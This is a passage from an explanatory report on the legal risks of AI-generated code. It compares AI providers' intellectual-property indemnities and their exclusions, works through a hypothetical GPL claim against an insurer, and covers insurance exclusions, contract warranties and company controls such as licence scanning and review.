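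Bans on AI-written code are hard to enforce, because a reviewer usually can't tell how a contributor produced a short fix. They still shift legal risk to a contributor who hides the use of AI, since that contributor has made a false statement and the project can point to its rule. Labelling AI-written code also depends on contributors' honesty, but it helps a project find the code in question if a copyright owner complains.

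These rules apply to a company when its staff send improvements back to the open-source projects it uses. If the insurer's engineer fixes a bug in QEMU with her AI assistant and signs off as usual, she may be certifying, under her work email address, that she has the right to submit the code when she doesn't know whether she does. QEMU has also asked contributors not to submit AI-generated code.

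## How much of the risk do providers' promises and company controls remove?

Neither the insurer's engineer nor her employer can tell whether a model copied forty lines of code from somebody else, yet the employer promises its brokers that the module infringes nobody's rights. The main AI providers offer business customers an indemnity against part of this risk, so the provider, which chose the training data, bears the cost of a covered lawsuit over output. But the indemnity comes with conditions that are harder to meet for shipped software than for an unedited picture.

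### What the four indemnities cover

Under its terms of 13 November 2026, OpenAI indemnifies API customers and customers on its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans against claims that their use of output infringes intellectual property rights. ConductAtlas (2026) lists ChatGPT Business, which small firms often buy instead, under the same main agreement, but the output indemnity does not mention that plan. The agreement's general indemnity covers claims that the service itself infringes, and in the May 2025 version OpenAI excluded claims arising from customer content. A firm on the Business plan should assume it has no cover for output unless OpenAI confirms otherwise in writing.

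Anthropic's indemnity covers paid use under its commercial terms, including claims about the data it used to train its models. A programmer's paid personal subscription comes under the consumer terms, so the indemnity doesn't apply.

Google's indemnity covers paid use of listed products. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) listed Gemini in Workspace, NotebookLM Enterprise and the generally available versions of models such as Gemini, Imagen and Veo. An undated copy of Google's clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* covers only "unmodified" output from Google's own models, including models the customer has fine-tuned. Google Cloud describes a separate indemnity for claims about training data.

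Microsoft's promise also extends to GitHub's business products. According to Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a GitHub customer must either set the duplicate filter to block matches or comply with the licences that the tool cites. A company that builds its own product on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test the product for reproduced material and keep the test report. If the product generates text or code, the company must also switch on the relevant filters. When it asks Microsoft to defend it, it must prove that it did all this.

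Providers' indemnities often don't cover prerelease products. OpenAI excludes beta services, and Google excludes products it has not made generally available, as the Synthedia newsletter article *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* pointed out. Engineers like to try new coding agents early, when providers often don't indemnify the results.

The table compares the exclusions that matter most for software. Microsoft's entries on editing and complaints follow the wording it introduced in 2023.

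| Provider | Output the customer has edited | Output combined with other material | Filters | Use after a credible complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No cover | No cover if combined with products or services from elsewhere | No cover if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant one | No cover if the customer should have known the output was likely to infringe |
| Anthropic | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the edits | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the combination | No specific condition | No cover for use the customer should know infringes |
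| Google | No cover | No exclusion in the output clause | No cover if the customer disabled or disregarded them | No cover after notice from the owner |
| Microsoft and GitHub | No cover if the customer should have known the edited version was likely to infringe | Depends on the customer's main contract | GitHub: block matches or comply with cited licences | No cover for use the customer should know is likely to infringe |

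OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude trade mark claims over a customer's use of output in trade. Anthropic also excludes claims that somebody infringed a patent by using an invention in the output.

Providers' indemnities are more generous in amount than in their conditions. Anthropic ordinarily limits its liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous twelve months, but it exempts the indemnity from that limit. ConductAtlas records a similar exemption in OpenAI's agreement, and Google's and Microsoft's standard cloud contracts have generally had one too.

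Customers should also check how easily the provider can change its promise. OpenAI's 2025 agreement barred it from materially reducing the output indemnity without the customer's written consent. Microsoft fixes its terms for the length of a subscription, though new features may come with new terms. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' posted notice, but not retroactively.

### A claim over 60 lines

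Suppose a programmer who publishes a library under the GPL writes to the insurer and says that 60 of the 2,000 lines in its pricing module are hers. The engineer used Claude Code through the company's account, so Anthropic's commercial terms apply. If the engineer had used a personal account, the insurer would have to defend itself.

The insurer has to tell Anthropic about the claim promptly, because Anthropic owes nothing if a delay materially harms the defence. Anthropic then picks the lawyers and decides whether to fight or settle. The insurer can reasonably reject a settlement that makes it admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing duty, such as publishing the module's source code. It cannot insist on a quick settlement to calm its brokers if Anthropic wants to fight.

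A claim that the output infringes copyright clearly qualifies. If the programmer also sues for breach of the GPL as a contract, Anthropic could argue that the contract claim doesn't concern an intellectual property right and leave it to the insurer.

The outcome also depends on where the 60 lines came from. Suppose the engineer's records show that 50 came from the assistant, of which she used 35 unchanged and edited 15. The other 10 were already in the old module she pasted in, because a colleague had copied them years earlier.

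| Lines in dispute | Anthropic's wording | OpenAI's wording, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 35 generated and unchanged | Probably covered | In doubt, because the insurer combined them with its own code |
| 15 generated and then edited | Probably covered if the copied text was already in the output | Probably excluded |
| 10 from the old module | Excluded, because they came from the insurer's input | Excluded if the insurer had no right to use them |

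The two exclusions differ on whether the customer's changes must have caused the claim. Anthropic excludes a claim only "to the extent" that it arises from the customer's modifications. If the assistant reproduced the programmer's 15 lines and the engineer only renamed the variables, the renaming didn't cause the copying, and the insurer has a good argument that the cover still applies. OpenAI's exclusion applies wherever the customer modified or transformed the output, or used it with other companies' products or services. Read literally, it would exclude most software that companies ship, because they rarely ship raw output by itself.

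OpenAI might not insist on that reading, and an arbitrator might reject one that left the promise with almost no effect. But customers will have few published decisions to go on, because Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement both send disputes to arbitration. Anthropic's terms also provide that neither party counts as the drafter, which weakens the customer's usual argument that an unclear clause should be read against the company that wrote it.

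Combining Anthropic's output with other code could also weaken the insurer's protection under Anthropic's wording. The complaint that the insurer copied 60 lines doesn't depend on the module's other 1,940 lines. But if the programmer argues that the insurer could ship the module only by offering all of it under the GPL, Anthropic could reply that this part of the dispute arises from combining its output with the insurer's code.

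The insurer's position gets worse if the assistant worked as an agent and downloaded the library from the web. Anthropic could then argue that the claim arises from content it did not provide. OpenAI likewise excludes output from a third party's offering and warns that code from Codex may be subject to open-source licences.

The programmer's letter also changes what the insurer knows. If the insurer keeps shipping the 60 lines after confirming that they match, it will probably lose its cover for the later copies under any of the four contracts. A licence scan that flagged the lines before release would have the same effect if nobody acted on it.

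If the insurer does everything right, having its legal defence covered may be worth more to it than having the damages covered. The library is a single work, so statutory damages for ordinary infringement could not exceed $30,000, even if the programmer had registered it in time. Legal fees would probably be higher than that.

### What an indemnity cannot do

Under an indemnity, the provider pays others on the customer's behalf, but a court could still order the insurer to withdraw the module. The insurer would then have to rewrite the lines, send brokers a new version and bear the loss of business in the meantime. Anthropic promises to defend the claim and pay the copyright owner any amount set by a court or an approved settlement, but not to cover these costs.

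Anthropic's promise does not cover the brokers either. It protects the customer and its personnel, successors and assigns, so a company that takes over the insurer may benefit, but a broker whom the programmer sues does not. If the insurer has promised to indemnify its brokers, Anthropic could argue that the brokers' claims against the insurer are contract claims.

A provider may also respond to a lawsuit by changing or ending its service. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could obtain the rights it needed, replace the service or, if neither was practicable, end the agreement and refund unused prepayments. If it ended the agreement, a company that had built its claims process around the model would have to find another.

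Providers' contracts give customers much weaker protection for trade secrets than against copyright claims. The uncapped indemnities don't cover the loss of a customer's own secret, and damages can't make it secret again. Suppose the insurer pays Anthropic $50,000 a year, and Anthropic breaches its duty of confidentiality by exposing the discounts in the insurer's pricing module. If rivals then undercut the insurer and cost it $2 million in profits, the contract excludes those lost profits and limits any other damages to $50,000. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed lost profits for a breach of confidentiality but normally capped total damages at twelve months' fees.

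An indemnity covers claims that other people bring against the insurer. It does not give the insurer copyright in the 1,400 lines that the assistant wrote and nobody edited, so it does not help if a rival copies them.

Customers make promises to providers too. Anthropic's customers must defend it against claims about their inputs. If the engineer pastes in the data vendor's repair costs and the vendor sues Anthropic, the insurer pays for Anthropic's defence as well as its own.

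### Insurance

A company's general liability insurance may not fill these gaps. Most US businesses have this cover, which pays for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury". The last category includes some copyright infringement in the policyholder's own advertisements, but standard policies exclude most other intellectual property claims.

Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms that many insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well. The definition of generative AI includes systems that create code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, an association of independent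 insurance agents.

The law firm Cohen Seglias confirms in *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* that the form is optional, so a company has to check whether its carrier has added it. More and more carriers are applying to state regulators to use the forms, according to Alana McMullin, a lawyer cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Commercial insurers in Australia are also moving from discussing AI exclusions to putting them into contracts, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*.

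The exclusions matter more for marketing than for software. An ordinary general liability policy in 2025 probably wouldn't have covered the programmer's claim over the 60 lines either, because the insurer shipped them in a product and did not use them in an advertisement. But if a generated drawing in an advertisement copies an illustrator's work, the older policy might have paid, and a policy with the exclusion probably will not. The phrase "arising out of" is broad, so a carrier could also try to refuse a claim over an advertisement that a person drew by hand after asking a chatbot for ideas.

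Other insurance policies fit the risk better. According to Fenwick, cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and technology errors and omissions policies, which protect firms whose software or services fail, could cover software errors. Neither kind used to mention AI, but carriers are now adding exclusions or, less often, express cover. A company should ask its carrier in writing whether its policy covers copyright claims over AI-generated code, and whether an employee pasting confidential data into a personal AI account counts as a breach. Carriers also ask applicants about their controls, and a company that describes rules its staff ignore gives the carrier a reason to dispute a later claim.

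Insurers have good reason to be cautious because, unlike a burst pipe, a single fault in a popular model can lead to claims against many companies. If the model has memorised a code library, thousands of its customers may ship the same lines and receive the same complaint. The same problem affects the providers' indemnities, which are uncapped but depend on the provider's ability to pay many customers at once.

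### What the company promises to others

Companies often promise others more than AI providers promise them. KJK points out that companies give assurances of ownership and non-infringement in customer contracts, acquisitions, securities disclosures and licences. If the insurer warrants that it owns everything it delivers, that warranty is probably false because of the 1,400 unedited lines.

KJK recommends basing promises to customers on what the provider's indemnity covers, so that the company knowingly accepts and prices any risk beyond it. The insurer could promise brokers that it has the right to license the module and will replace any infringing part, without promising that it owns every line. It could also limit what it will pay for claims over AI-generated code. Large customers may refuse these terms and ask for more, such as a list of the AI tools used or notice before the supplier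 adds a new one.

In an acquisition, the buyer may ask the seller to warrant that staff used AI only under business terms, entered no secrets into public tools and put no generated code into important products without review. The seller lists its exceptions in a disclosure schedule. An honest list protects the seller from a later claim, but the buyer can use it to ask for a lower price or hold back part of the payment. Warranty insurance normally doesn't cover the listed problems, because it excludes whatever the buyer already knew.

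If a contractor writes the module with an AI assistant, the provider's indemnity belongs to the contractor. The insurer has only the contractor's own promise, and a small studio may be unable to pay. The insurer should find out which account the contractor uses and ask for the generation records along with the code.

### What company controls change

Approving certain tools has the widest legal effect of any control. A company account replaces consumer terms with a duty of confidentiality and a ban on training, and it provides an indemnity if the plan includes one. It also gives the employer access to the records it needs to make a claim. The approval only helps if staff use the tools. KJK cites figures showing that 69% of organisations suspect or have evidence that employees use prohibited public AI services, even though 64% have formal AI governance committees. KJK adds that when staff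 use of AI has moved beyond a company's policy, the policy can become evidence that the company knew of the risk.

Better evidence on whether policies work is hard to find. KJK reports that 63% of organisations that suffered a breach had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. It also reports that unsanctioned AI use was involved in a fifth of breaches and added about $670,000 to their average cost. Both figures come from IBM, which sells security software. Companies without a policy may also have weaker security in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much a policy alone would save.

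Limits on what staff may enter protect secrets and help the company keep its confidentiality agreements. They also keep other people's material out of the inputs, for which the provider's contract makes the company responsible. They don't reduce the risk from code that a model has memorised. The Verizon analysis that found source code to be the leading category covered more than 850,000 uploads flagged by data-loss software. Such software therefore detects a lot of risky traffic on company devices, but the analysis doesn't measure how much it misses, and it can't detect what an employee types into a personal phone. A ban on entering anything confidential may also push staff towards personal accounts, since almost everything useful at work is confidential.

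Licence scanning can reduce the risk of infringement. If a scan finds MIT-licensed lines before release, the insurer can comply by adding the required notice. If it finds GPL lines, the insurer can replace them before any broker receives a copy. Scanning also makes it easier to argue that any infringement was not wilful, if somebody acts on the results.

The strongest figures on scanning come from Black Duck, which sells scanning tools. According to KJK, its latest audit found licence conflicts in 68% of 947 commercial codebases, up from 56% a year earlier. Black Duck partly blames AI assistants that reproduce copyleft code without its licence. The audit shows that a scanner finds conflicts, but not how much routine scanning reduces them, because it doesn't compare companies that scan routinely with similar ones that don't. The rise may also partly reflect a change in the mix of companies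 audited.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from December 2027, will require companies that sell software in the EU to keep an inventory of the software's components. The inventory lists whole packages, such as libraries, so it won't include 60 lines that a model reproduced inside one of the company's own files. Companies need a scanner that compares fragments of code to find those lines.

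Human review before release reduces infringement less than many policies assume. A reviewer can see that code works, but she can't tell that it was copied from a library she doesn't know. Review helps when she has a scan report, or when an agent's log shows that it copied a file and deleted the copyright or licence notice. Her changes may also add human authorship. According to the surveys KJK cites, about three quarters of organisations check AI-generated code for security and about half check its licensing, while fewer than a quarter review it comprehensively.

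Reviewers may also be too trusting. KJK cites an experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than developers without one and were more confident that it was secure. The experiment was independent of the tool sellers, and it gives some reason to doubt that reviewers read code carefully before approving it. However, it used older models and did not directly test whether reviewers notice copying.

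The insurer's priorities depend more on the law than on these statistics. Company accounts come first because they affect confidentiality, evidence and the indemnity. The filters should be locked so that engineers can't switch them off to save time. Scanning comes next, for anything that leaves the company. Thorough human review is expensive, so the insurer should reserve it for the parts of the module it most wants to own.

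### Editing the output and keeping the cover

The last of those controls conflicts with the first, because the engineer should change generated code substantially and creatively to gain copyright in it, but leave it unchanged to keep the indemnity under Google's or OpenAI's wording.

Light editing gives the worst result because small corrections rarely earn copyright or fix infringement but still count as modifications. An engineer who tidies every suggestion to match the house style may lose the provider's indemnity for all of them and gain almost no copyright.

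Heavy editing makes more sense, because it adds protectable expression and can remove the copied passage. But if some of the copied text survives, editing still weakens the insurer's position, since the provider will say that the customer transformed the output. The insurer then needs to prove what the model originally returned. If an engineer saves the raw output as its own version before she changes anything, that version can show that it already contained the programmer's 15 lines. Anthropic's wording leaves room to argue that the copying came before her edits, though Google's "unmodified" leaves very little.

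A large customer can try to negotiate the clause so that it excludes only claims that would not have arisen without the customer's changes, and so that putting output into the customer's own software does not count as a combination. Smaller customers usually have to accept the standard terms and organise their work around them.

An engineer might be able to claim authorship of output she never edited if she put her own expression into the prompt, for example as detailed pseudocode. But the provider won't cover a legal claim that arises from the pseudocode itself.

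The insurer could also divide the module. Its people would write the discount rules by hand and let the assistant generate routine parts such as reading dates and retrying failed connections. They would scan the generated files, keep them separate from the handwritten ones and avoid editing them. The combination problem in OpenAI's terms would remain, but the insurer would own the part that rivals want. It would also have its best claim to the provider's cover for the routine code, where models are more likely to repeat somebody else's work.
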